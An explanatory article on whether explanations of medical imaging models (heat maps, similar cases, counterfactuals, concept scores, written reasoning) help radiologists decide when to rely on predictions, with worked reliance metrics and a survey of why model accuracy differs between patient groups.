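# Using a model's explanations to decide when experts should rely on its predictions, and how accuracy gaps between groups bear on wider deployment

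## The decisions to be made and the kinds of explanation available

Machine-learning models provide predictions to experts in medicine and other fields, who decide what to do with them. An explanation is any account of why a model gave its prediction, whether the model produces it with the prediction or other software produces it afterwards. Developers add explanations partly so that experts can judge when to rely on a model. Institutions must also decide for which people and in which places to use the model.

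Suppose a radiologist opens the chest X-ray of a 70-year-old woman with a cough. The hospital's software gives a 0.8 probability of pneumonia and lays a coloured patch over the lower right lung, the area that contributed most to that number. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes an early neural network of this kind, which takes a frontal chest X-ray and outputs a probability and a coloured map. Some commercial products draw boxes instead. In August, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) cleared one of them, AZmed's Rayvolve AZchest. It marks four kinds of finding, including consolidation, in which something other than air fills the lung's air sacs, as happens in pneumonia.

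### Three decisions

The radiologist decides whether to follow a prediction for a particular patient, and can draw on the image, the patient's history, years of training and whatever the software displays. AZchest shows the unmarked image first and the marked copy second, because AZmed sells the product as a second-reading aid. The marked copy lists what the software found and what it looked for but did not find. It does not list how often the software has been wrong on 70-year-old women or on images from the scanner being used. A radiologist who knows these error rates has learned them from documents, training or experience.

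The hospital decides whether to use the model for this kind of patient, within limits set by the manufacturer and the regulator. The FDA cleared AZchest for patients aged 18 and over, so the label covers the woman with the cough but not a nine-year-old. The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2026) advises imaging practices to set up a governance group of clinical, technical and compliance leaders, and to test each product locally before deployment. The ACR says a practice that wants to try an adult product on children should first evaluate it on children's images, and one that treats children but buys an adults-only product should write down why and what it will do about the patients left out.

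Such groups can be large. *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology* describes one British teaching hospital's board, which includes radiologists, radiographers, emergency doctors, image-analysis researchers, managers and IT staff, and works with a body of patients. But a radiologist interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* said that many British hospital trusts still have no such group.

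A governance group sees error rates over many patients, not individual cases like the woman with the cough. Its figures come from the manufacturer and from local validation, which tests the model on data from the place where the hospital will use it. The manufacturer knows most about how it trained the model, but US law obliges it to supply only the standard instructions for use. ACR encourages manufacturers to also share summaries of the training data and results for relevant subgroups (parts of the population or data that share a trait, such as age, skin tone or type of scanner).

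Extending the model to new hospitals or populations involves more people. The manufacturer may ask for a wider label, the regulator rules on the request, and each new hospital decides whether to buy. US rules for one class of image-reading software require enough test cases from important groups to estimate performance in each, and a label that names situations in which the device may fail. (The consultancy Innolitics reproduces these rules alongside the clearance of ChestView, another chest X-ray product.) The regulator judges the model on test data from other hospitals' patients, and the new hospital knows its own patients and scanners but has no results from the model yet. *From scanner to scalpel* describes this as a gap between authorising a product and being ready to use it locally, and notes that many health systems leave the key choices about validation and oversight to individual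 organisations. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) proposes that an institution first test the model offline on its own data, then run a limited trial, then deploy it fully, and finally assess its value and keep monitoring it.

An explanation of one prediction is directly relevant only to the radiologist's decision. The hospital and the regulator need to know how the model behaves across many patients. Explanations can help them if someone collects many and finds a pattern. For example, the pattern might be that the model relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with it.

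### Sensitivity, specificity, AUROC and calibration

Suppose the hospital tries the model on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia, and treats any probability of 0.5 or more as an alarm. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease for whom the model raises an alarm. If it raises one for 80 of the 100, sensitivity is 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease for whom it raises no alarm. If it raises none for 810 of the other 900, specificity is 90%. Lowering the threshold catches more pneumonia but produces more false alarms, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. ChestView uses two thresholds. It draws a dotted box when its confidence passes the lower one, chosen for high sensitivity, and a solid box when its confidence also passes the higher one, chosen for high specificity.

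The chance that a particular alarm is correct depends on how common pneumonia is, as well as on sensitivity and specificity. In the example, the model raises 170 alarms and 80 are right, a little under half. In a clinic where only 20 patients in 1,000 have pneumonia, the same model with the same sensitivity and specificity would raise 114 alarms and 16 would be right, about one in seven. A radiologist in the clinic therefore has good reason to be more sceptical of an alarm than a radiologist in the hospital.

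AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For example, a model might give scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three patients with pneumonia, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three without. There are nine ways to pair a patient who has pneumonia with one who doesn't, and the model ranks every pair correctly except 0.4 against 0.6, so its AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

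Halving all six scores leaves AUROC at 0.89 because their order does not change. But no patient then reaches the threshold of 0.5, so sensitivity drops from two thirds to zero. A hospital that looked only at AUROC would miss this drop. Halving the scores also changes calibration, the agreement between the model's confidence and the share of its predictions that prove correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 patients with a score of 0.8 have pneumonia.

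A model can be well calibrated over all patients but poorly calibrated for some groups of them. Say that 80 of those 100 patients had their X-ray on the department's fixed machine, and 68 of them (85%) have pneumonia. The other 20 had theirs on a portable machine, and 12 of them (60%) have pneumonia. The total is 80 in 100, which matches the model's 0.8, but anyone reading a portable image should treat that 0.8 as 0.6. This is why *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends that hospitals validate models on representative local data, and adjust thresholds and calibration where necessary and legally permitted.

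### What each kind of explanation shows

A confidence score alone, such as the 0.8, gives no reason for the prediction, but if it is well calibrated it may be the most useful number on the screen. Researchers therefore use it as a comparison. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes an experiment on skin disease in which some participants saw only the prediction and its confidence, while others saw similar images, a heat map or an explanation from a language model.

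Heat maps, also called feature attributions, score each part of the input by its influence on the prediction. In *CheXNet* the last image-processing layer of the network produces a set of small grids, f₁, f₂ and so on. Each grid records how strongly some learned pattern appears at each place in the X-ray. The network also holds a weight for each grid, w₁, w₂ and so on, which sets how much that pattern counts towards pneumonia. The heat map is the weighted sum:

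M(x, y) = w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + …

Rajpurkar and colleagues then stretch this coarse map to the size of the X-ray and overlay it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many variants. Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used for pneumonia models, weights each grid by how much the pneumonia score would change if that grid changed slightly. Occlusion covers one region of the image at a time and records how much the prediction changes, which requires no access to the network's internals. All of these methods mark a location but don't show what the model detected there. A bright patch over the lower right lung could equally mean that the model detected consolidation or a tube lying across that spot.

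With similar past cases, the radiologist sees earlier X-rays that resemble the new one, along with their diagnoses. The model picks the X-rays closest to the new one in its internal representation of images. If three of these X-rays all came from patients with pneumonia, the radiologist can look at them and judge whether the resemblance is medical or comes from the scanner.

A counterfactual is a slightly altered version of the input that makes the model change its prediction. Here it could be a copy of the woman's X-ray with the haze in the lower right lung removed, which lowers the model's probability to 0.3. Counterfactuals are easier to read when the input is a table of measurements. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) give an example in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, for a model that predicts which ward patients will deteriorate. The model would no longer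 have ranked one patient among the riskiest 5% if the patient had had a lower heart rate, slower breathing, less supplemental oxygen and higher blood pressure. This describes how the model responds to its inputs and doesn't show that lowering the heart rate would make the patient safer.

Concept scores explain a prediction in medical terms. The screen might show consolidation 0.9, fluid around the lung 0.2, enlarged heart 0.1. In a concept bottleneck model, the network first estimates these concepts and then computes the diagnosis from them alone, so the radiologist can correct a concept and watch the diagnosis change. Training such a model requires people to label the concepts in thousands of images, which is slow. Other methods look for concepts inside a network that has already been trained and estimate how sensitive its prediction is to each.

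Some models are simple enough to read directly. For example, a scoring sheet might give one point each for fever, fast breathing, low blood oxygen and age over 65, and predict pneumonia at three points. It needs no separate explanation because anyone can redo the sum, but it cannot use an X-ray until a person or another model has turned the image into a few entries on the sheet. The if-then rules that Brown and colleagues show to clinicians look similar, but software derives each rule from a model that nobody can read, after the model has made its prediction, and the rule covers only one patient and altered versions of that patient's data.

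The last kind of explanation is written reasoning, which a language model produces with its answer, such as "Hazy opacity in the right lower lung, hiding the edge of the diaphragm; consistent with pneumonia." In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) show physicians two forms of text, a short report like the ones radiologists write and a chatbot that answers questions about the image. They also pair each form with a heat map or a box.

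### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reports what drove the prediction, and plausible if it convinces a reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible even if the prediction is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful.

The model might have given 0.8 because of a marker that the emergency department prints in the corner of its images, since emergency patients have pneumonia more often than others. A heat map that highlights the corner would then be faithful, even though it looks absurd, and the radiologist would learn from it that the prediction relied on the marker. A sentence about haze in the right lower lung would be plausible but unfaithful, even if the haze were there, because the model didn't base its prediction on it.

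*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) describes how unfaithful explanations arise. A developer attaches a second component to the model and trains it on human-written explanations. The component learns to produce text that resembles them, but nothing in its training ties that text to the computation behind the prediction. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the training of large language models similarly favours plausibility, and *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) raises the same worry about text that accompanies image models.

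Researchers can easily measure plausibility by asking people or by checking whether the highlighted region matches the one an expert marked. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can directly observe why a model made a prediction. Researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem. *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis*, a review, treats heat maps that correspond with radiologists' observations as visual confirmation of a model's predictions. Such a match shows that the map is plausible, but on its own it is weak evidence that the model used the lung the way a radiologist would.

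### Trust and reliance

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so a person can have one without the other. A radiologist with forty X-rays left at the end of a night shift may have a low opinion of the software and accept its output anyway. Another may rate the software as excellent in a questionnaire and still ignore it. We therefore can't determine what happens to patients from a survey of trust.

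*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how researchers measure reliance. Overreliance means following the model when it is wrong. For example, the haze on the woman's X-ray is an old scar, but the radiologist reports pneumonia because of the model's 0.8, and she takes antibiotics she doesn't need. Underreliance means rejecting the model when it is right. In this case she does have pneumonia, but the radiologist dismisses the whole output because the coloured patch sits a little too low, and she goes home untreated. AZmed warns against overreliance in its manual for AZchest, which can outline a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). It tells users that the outline is only a pointer, that the disease may extend beyond it, and that they must always inspect the original image.

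Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. An expert can be highly accurate without relying on the model appropriately. If the model is right about 90 patients in 100, a radiologist who accepts every prediction without checking is also right about 90, but has overrelied on the model in the ten cases it got wrong. A second radiologist who corrects five of those errors but wrongly overrules five correct predictions is also right about 90. To distinguish the two, a study has to measure how often each radiologist follows the model when it is right and, separately, how often each follows it when it is wrong.

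## Theory: when an explanation can improve the decision to rely

A radiologist who disagrees with the model should follow it if the model is more likely to be right, given the image, the patient's history, the prediction, its confidence and any explanation. This rule assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If missing pneumonia is worse than prescribing unneeded antibiotics, the radiologist should compare the expected harm of each choice instead. People apply the rule using their own estimates, which may be poor. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, name three influences on reliance: how correct the model seems, how correct users think they are, and what is at stake.

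The rule depends on what the expert could know at the time of the decision, whereas appropriate reliance, as defined above, depends on how each case turned out. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) give the example of two loan applicants with identical data. The model predicts that both will repay, but the second defaults. Judged by outcome, the bank was right to follow the model for the first applicant and wrong for the second, though nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to judge the expert's strategy. Outcomes over many cases are still useful for judging a strategy, since an expert with a good one will be right more often.

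An explanation helps an expert who already follows the rule only if it tends to look different when the model is right than when it is wrong. If the coloured patch looks equally convincing in both cases, it gives the expert no reason to change the decision. An explanation without this information can still help or harm experts who don't follow the rule, because it may make them follow the model more often.

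### A hundred cases

Suppose an expert and a model judge the same 100 cases. Both are right in 60, only the model in 20, only the expert in 10, and neither in 10. Alone, the model would be right in 80 cases and the expert in 70. The decision to rely on the model matters in the 30 disputed cases, meaning those where exactly one of them is right.

Without an explanation, the expert follows the model in 60% of disputed cases, whether or not it is right. Accuracy is 60 + 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 76. The developer then adds heat maps, which reassure the expert, who now follows the model in 90% of disputed cases, again whether or not it is right. Accuracy rises to 60 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 79. A trial would show an improvement, even though the expert is no better at spotting the model's errors and now accepts nine of the ten avoidable errors instead of six.

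Suppose that in 100 cases from a subgroup, the model and the expert are both right in 50, only the model is right in 10, only the expert is right in 20, and neither is right in 20. The same change in behaviour lowers accuracy from 64% to 61%.

| What the expert does in disputed cases | Accuracy, first 100 cases | Accuracy, subgroup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never follows the model | 70 | 70 |
| Follows it in 60%, regardless of correctness | 76 | 64 |
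| Follows it in 90%, regardless of correctness | 79 | 61 |
| Always follows it | 80 | 60 |
| Always picks whichever is right | 90 | 80 |

If an expert's decision to follow the model doesn't depend on whether the model is correct, the resulting accuracy is always between the expert's own and the model's. To beat both, the expert has to follow the model more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

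Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use two rates to measure how well people choose when to rely on a model. People give an answer, see the model's advice, and can then revise their answer. Among cases where the person was wrong at first and the model was right, the switching rate (the paper's term is relative AI reliance) is the share in which the person switches to the correct answer. Among cases where the person was right at first and the model was wrong, the keeping rate (relative self-reliance) is the share in which the person keeps the correct answer. Cases where the model confirms the first answer count towards neither rate, because they don't show whether the person relied on the model.

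Write s for the switching rate and k for the keeping rate. If both are right in B cases, only the model in M and only the expert in E, then:

accuracy = B + M × s + E × k

In the example, the heat maps raise s from 60% to 90% and lower k from 40% to 10%. The first group gains six correct cases because experts switch more often, and loses three because they keep their own answers less often. In the subgroup, where the values of M and E are swapped, the gain is three and the loss is six. An explanation that raised s to 80% and k to 70% would help both groups. Experts using it would get 83 cases right in the first group and 72 in the subgroup, more than either the model or the expert would alone.

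Experiments with members of the public show that explanations can raise accuracy just by making people follow the model more. In one, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from a model that was much more accurate than they were. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed the data. Highlighting the words that influenced the model raised participants' accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by about 7. Random highlights contain no information about the review or the model, so much of the benefit probably came from a greater willingness to follow the model.

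*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test in an experiment on used-car prices. The model combined an assessment based on photographs with one based on the car's specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the model was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Participants who could see both assessments still followed the model more when the assessments agreed, and did not become more careful when they disagreed. Written explanations also led participants to follow the model more often, but did not help them tell good advice from bad. Accuracy still improved, as one would expect when people more often follow a model that is right 75% of the time.

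The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues is more favourable to explanations. It also used hotel reviews, with 199 participants and advice designed to be wrong half the time. Highlighting influential words raised the switching rate from 30% to 39%, while the keeping rate fell from 72% to 69%, a change that could easily be chance. If the highlights had only made people more compliant, the keeping rate should have fallen about as much as the switching rate rose. But the rise in switching was only borderline significant, and final accuracy did not differ significantly (56% with highlights and 54% without).

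Both rates require a first answer given without the model. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, object that many real decisions don't include one, and that people may cling to a first answer once they have given it. They work instead from the model's accuracy p and the share A of all its recommendations that the person follows. For yes-or-no decisions by someone who can't tell right advice from wrong:

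accuracy = A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p)

If a model is right 70% of the time and a person follows it 70% of the time, whether or not it is right, the person's decisions are correct 58% of the time, 49% from following correct predictions and 9% from rejecting wrong ones. Following the model ten percentage points more often adds four points of accuracy, up to the model's own 70%, even though the person is no better at judging when the model is right.

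### What an ideal expert would gain

Suppose the heat map does carry some information in the first group of 100 cases. It falls on the lung in 20 of the 30 disputed cases, and the model is right in 17 of these. It falls elsewhere in the other ten, and the model is right in three. An expert who knew these figures would follow the model when the map falls on the lung and override it otherwise, for an accuracy of 60 + 17 + 7 = 84. That is higher than the model's 80 but lower than the possible 90, because relying on the map leads to the wrong answer in six disputed cases.

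Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use two such figures to judge real decision-makers. Their baseline is the score from always following the model or never following it, whichever is higher, here 80. Their benchmark is the best score anyone could get with the information available, here 84. They divide a person's shortfall from the benchmark into reliance loss, which comes from following the model too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. To separate the two, they calculate the best possible score for someone who follows the model as often as the person does but picks the cases as well as the information allows.

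An expert who ignores where the map falls and follows the model in 60% of disputed cases scores 76, eight points below the benchmark. The best possible score at that rate is 82.6, so 1.4 points are reliance loss and 6.6 are discrimination loss. At 90% the expert scores 79 and the best possible score is 81.2, so reliance loss is 2.8 points and discrimination loss is 2.2. Discrimination loss falls by two thirds even though the expert still ignores the map, because an expert who overrides the model in only three disputed cases can make few wrong overrides. A drop in discrimination loss is therefore weak evidence of better judgement when people have also begun to follow the model more.

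The division can still change how one interprets an experiment. Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law school admission test with help from a model about as accurate as they were. The teams did better than either people or the model alone, but explanations added nothing, and the researchers suspected overreliance. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants followed the model too often, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Nearly all the shortfall was discrimination loss. Making these participants more sceptical in general would have helped little, because they needed to know which answers to doubt. The main analysis assumes the ideal decision-maker knows the observed cases exactly, which sets the benchmark too high, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

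Guo, Ustun and Hullman go further and prove that an ideal decision-maker never gains from an explanation of the usual kind. The software computes the explanation z from the input x and the prediction ŷ. Anyone who has x and ŷ, and knows how they relate to the true answer s, could in principle work out z as well. Learning z therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged:

P(s | x, ŷ, z) = P(s | x, ŷ)

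The best decision then also stays the same. By the same reasoning, the prediction doesn't help an ideal decision-maker who has all the model's inputs, such as an ideal radiologist who can get all the same information from the X-ray.

The case for explanations therefore depends on the limits of real experts. A radiologist may miss a faint haze until a heat map highlights it, or may see everything relevant and still make a poor decision. The proof also assumes that the decision-maker knows how the model's errors relate to its inputs. Few radiologists know that a model responds to a marker in the corner of the image. A heat map can show them this, even though it adds no information about the patient beyond what is in the X-ray.

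Researchers can estimate how much an explanation might improve decisions before testing it on people. Guo, Ustun and Hullman did this for the decision whether to perform a biopsy, using public chest X-ray data. Making full use of the information about each patient would improve the expected payoff by about a quarter over treating every patient alike. Heat-map scores and similar past cases contained only a small part of that information, and added little to the decisions that software inferred from radiologists' written reports. Most of the possible benefit would have to come from explanations that help people read the X-ray better. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) applies the same idea to choosing a model, and finds that people improve more with a model whose predictions contain information they have not already used.

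### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions on individual cases only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. In their main example, a model predicts that a maze has a route to the exit, and the user must decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the user has to solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If the model draws the route, the user can trace it in seconds, accept the answer if the route is valid, and search for another route only if it isn't. The person and the model together can then outperform either alone, even when the model is less accurate than the person.

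It doesn't matter here whether the explanation is faithful. The drawn line is just as easy to check however the model found the route, even if it guessed. A faithful explanation may also be useless for checking. The full list of weights in a large linear model shows exactly how it reached its answer, but nobody can tell from the list whether the answer is true.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people often accept a model's answer unchecked because they weigh the effort of checking against the likely benefit and find the effort too great. If reading an explanation takes as long as doing the task, the explanation saves no effort and overreliance should stay the same. They tested this in five maze experiments with 731 participants and a simulated model. Explanations made no difference to overreliance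 on easy mazes, but on harder mazes people who saw explanations overrelied less than people who saw only predictions. Overreliance also fell when the explanations were easier to follow and when correct answers earned more money.

Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, the team outperformed both the person and the model. The team also did so in three of the other 24, but in those three, teams did just as well with predictions and confidence scores alone. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, so their table is consistent with the theory but does not test it independently. The successes also come from mazes and question-answering, where a correct answer is easy to recognise.

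Medical images fall in between. If the software draws a box around a suspected rib fracture, a radiologist can look there and often confirm or rule it out quickly. If it draws no box, the radiologist must search the whole image. Fok and Weld note the same asymmetry in mazes, where an invalid route doesn't prove that no valid one exists. The woman with the cough is a harder case, since a patch over her lower right lung directs attention to the haze but can't establish whether it is pneumonia or an old scar. Nobody can verify a prediction about the future, such as which ward patients will deteriorate, by the time the decision is due.

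An explanation might also help by showing that the model relied on something irrelevant, such as the emergency department's marker. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom improves results. Models often make mistakes for reasons that look credible, so the explanation gives the radiologist no cause for suspicion. A model can also be right for a bad reason. Even if it relied on the marker, the woman may still have pneumonia, so the radiologist has to read the X-ray from scratch.

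Guo, Ustun and Hullman dispute the claim that explanations must allow verification. They point out that information can improve a decision without revealing the answer, by helping people judge when to use their own knowledge. For example, suppose a radiologist who is right on 70% of portable X-rays reads a note that the model is right on only 60% of them. The note gives the radiologist a good reason to override the model when they disagree, even though it doesn't verify the prediction for any particular patient. A reliable warning about a type of case can therefore help people tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, as verification can. In Lai and Tan's experiment, telling participants the model's accuracy left them with less discrimination loss than showing them heat maps did.

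### Understanding and track record

A note of that kind comes from the model's track record, and some philosophers hold that a good track record is enough to justify belief. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. London argues that medicine often lacks sound knowledge of causes, and that careful evidence of accuracy should count for more than an explanation. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), argue that people can be justified in believing the output of a process that is usually right, even if they can't follow its steps. They count validation, robustness tests and the method's history of use as evidence of reliability. They add that ethical questions about acting on an output remain even when believing it is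 justified.

A track record summarizes the cases that went into it, so it can hide a subgroup in which the model is less accurate than the expert. Suppose the subgroup above makes up a tenth of a hospital's patients. The model is right in 60% of these cases and 80% of the others, so its overall record is 78%, compared with the expert's 70%. An expert who follows the model because of that record will do worse on the subgroup than they would by using their own judgment. A separate record for the subgroup would solve this without anyone having to understand the model, provided that someone thought to collect it and had enough cases.

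Even an accurate record has limited use if it is only a single figure. Fok and Weld note that a team that always defers to whichever party has been more accurate can never outperform both. A more detailed record can help the team do so. If a model rarely raises false alarms but often misses disease, an expert can accept its positive findings and concentrate on checking its negative ones.

Understanding a model is most useful where the model has no record yet. Suppose a hospital knows that the model relies on the emergency department's marker, and wants to use it at a clinic that prints no markers. The hospital can predict that accuracy will fall there before the model is used on any of the clinic's patients. It could not predict this from the model's excellent record at the first hospital. Fok and Weld, who doubt that faithful explanations help with individual decisions, accept that such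 explanations may help people predict whether a model will work in new conditions.

This argument requires a faithful explanation and knowledge of how the new site differs. A hospital that knows about the marker may not know that the model also responds to the contrast settings of a particular scanner. Finding a shortcut is good evidence that the model will fail where the shortcut is missing, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the model will work elsewhere. A hospital can use its understanding of the model to decide what to test, then use local validation to check whether its prediction about the model was correct. Similarly, doctors relied on aspirin because of what happened to patients who took it.

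### What heat maps cannot guarantee

The argument from understanding also assumes that explanations reveal how a model behaves. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of the most popular methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can fail to do so. The theorems cover methods that, like these two, are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its output for a reference input, or its average output over reference inputs. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of models equal the sum of its scores for each model.

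Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of deterioration from breathing rate alone. It predicts a risk of 0.2 for the reference patient and 0.8 for this patient, who breathes faster. Completeness then requires the score for breathing rate to be 0.6, the difference between the two predictions. The score would be 0.6 whether the predicted risk is still rising at this patient's breathing rate or has peaked and begun to fall. A clinician therefore can't tell from the score whether slightly faster breathing would raise or lower the prediction.

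Bilodeau and colleagues show that the difficulty extends to models with many inputs. In their setting, a user must use only the scores to answer a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour, such as whether the output is sensitive to a given feature near this input. If the model could be any member of a moderately rich family, a condition neural networks easily meet, the user may do no better than random guessing. The results apply to several common uses of heat maps, including looking for shortcuts and advising people on what they could change to get a different decision.

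The theorems describe what can happen in the worst case, so they don't show that every heat map of every trained network is uninformative. Real networks may behave more regularly than the worst cases in the family of possible models, and users may know more than the scores. The theorems also don't cover methods that lack either property, though such methods aren't guaranteed to work. Occlusion, for example, is not complete in general, because the effects of covering regions one at a time need not add up to the effect of covering them all.

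Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what question to answer, then testing the model directly by running it repeatedly on altered inputs. If a hospital suspects that its pneumonia model relies on the corner marker, it can erase the marker from several hundred X-rays, run the model again and compare the scores.

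## Why a model's accuracy differs between groups

A model's overall accuracy is an average, and a small group of patients barely moves it. Suppose a model is right about 92% of the patients in a group that makes up 95% of a hospital's intake, and about 62% of the other 5%. Its overall accuracy is:

0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 62% = 90.5%

The model's overall accuracy is 90.5%, but it would be 92% if the model did as well on the small group as on everyone else. Someone who saw only the overall figure would not suspect that the model is wrong about more than a third of the patients in the small group.

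Separate figures for each group would expose the gap, but figures for small groups are imprecise. A test on 1,000 patients would include about 50 from the small group, and their measured accuracy could easily come out anywhere from 50% to 75%. That is precise enough to reveal a 30-point gap but not a five-point one. With several groups, the best and worst results will also differ by chance, even if the model is equally accurate for all. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* that, for models that read chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, chance alone would typically produce a gap of 0.046 between the highest and lowest AUROCs across race groups.

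### Too few examples and poor measurements

A model trained on few examples from a group can learn patterns that hold in those examples but not in the group as a whole. If the training data contain only 20 children with pneumonia, and most of them happen to have a feeding tube, the model may learn to treat the tube as a sign of pneumonia. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a chest X-ray model did worse on younger and older patients, who were scarce in its training data. This is consistent with the explanation above, but age also affects which diseases people have and how hard their images are to read, so scarcity may not fully explain the gap.

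Researchers blame unrepresentative data more often than any other cause. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, reports that researchers attributed 38% of the instances of bias in the literature to unrepresentative data and 19% to faulty labels. According to the review, these shares show how often researchers report each cause, not how much it contributes.

More training examples don't help if the input lacks the necessary information. One model for detecting retinopathy, a disease of the retina, had a sensitivity of 87% in validation. In public clinics in northern India, its sensitivity was between 60% and 80%, and its specificity fell as low as 14%. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes part of the drop to the clinics' cameras, which photographed the eye through an undilated pupil and produced poorer images than those in the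 validation set.

In a chest X-ray, the beam normally enters through the back if the patient can stand, but usually through the front if the patient is in bed, which makes the heart look larger. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to detect an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) on X-rays from Stanford. It caught 59% of cases when the beam entered through the back and 46% when it entered through the front. A group that more often needs bedside X-rays will therefore get worse predictions, even if the model makes the same prediction for identical images. Bissoto and colleagues note that gaps between men and women often come from associated factors like this, such as tubes and other support devices, rather than from sex itself.

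### Labels that are wrong in a pattern

If labelling errors fall mostly on one group, the model can learn a wrong rule for that group. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found this in a commercial model that US health systems use to choose patients with complex health needs for extra care. The model scores patients by how much it predicts their care will cost. Because of unequal access to care, the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so the model gave Black patients lower scores than their health warranted.

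The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment in the programme. At that percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

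Comparing accuracy by race would not have revealed this problem, because the model predicted costs equally well for both groups, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* points out. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* adds that cost would have passed a conventional check of the measure, since it is easy to measure reliably. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they also had diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs, which gave them a separate measure of health. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with the number of chronic conditions. The new target removed more than 80% of the bias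 by one measure.

Extra inputs can make this kind of error worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, give an example from criminal justice. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there catch a larger share of offences, so the same arrest record suggests that the person living there has committed fewer. A model that predicts arrests will correctly use the neighbourhood to forecast more arrests for this person. A judge who reads the forecast as a risk of crime will wrongly conclude that this person is the more likely of the two to offend.

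Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving an input out of a model improves its predictions of the true outcome if, with the other inputs held fixed, that input correlates with the recorded label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. The simple version of the result also assumes that the model uses the input linearly. Researchers can calculate the correlation with the recorded label from their data, but they rarely observe the true outcome, so they have to judge the other correlation from what they know about how the labels arose.

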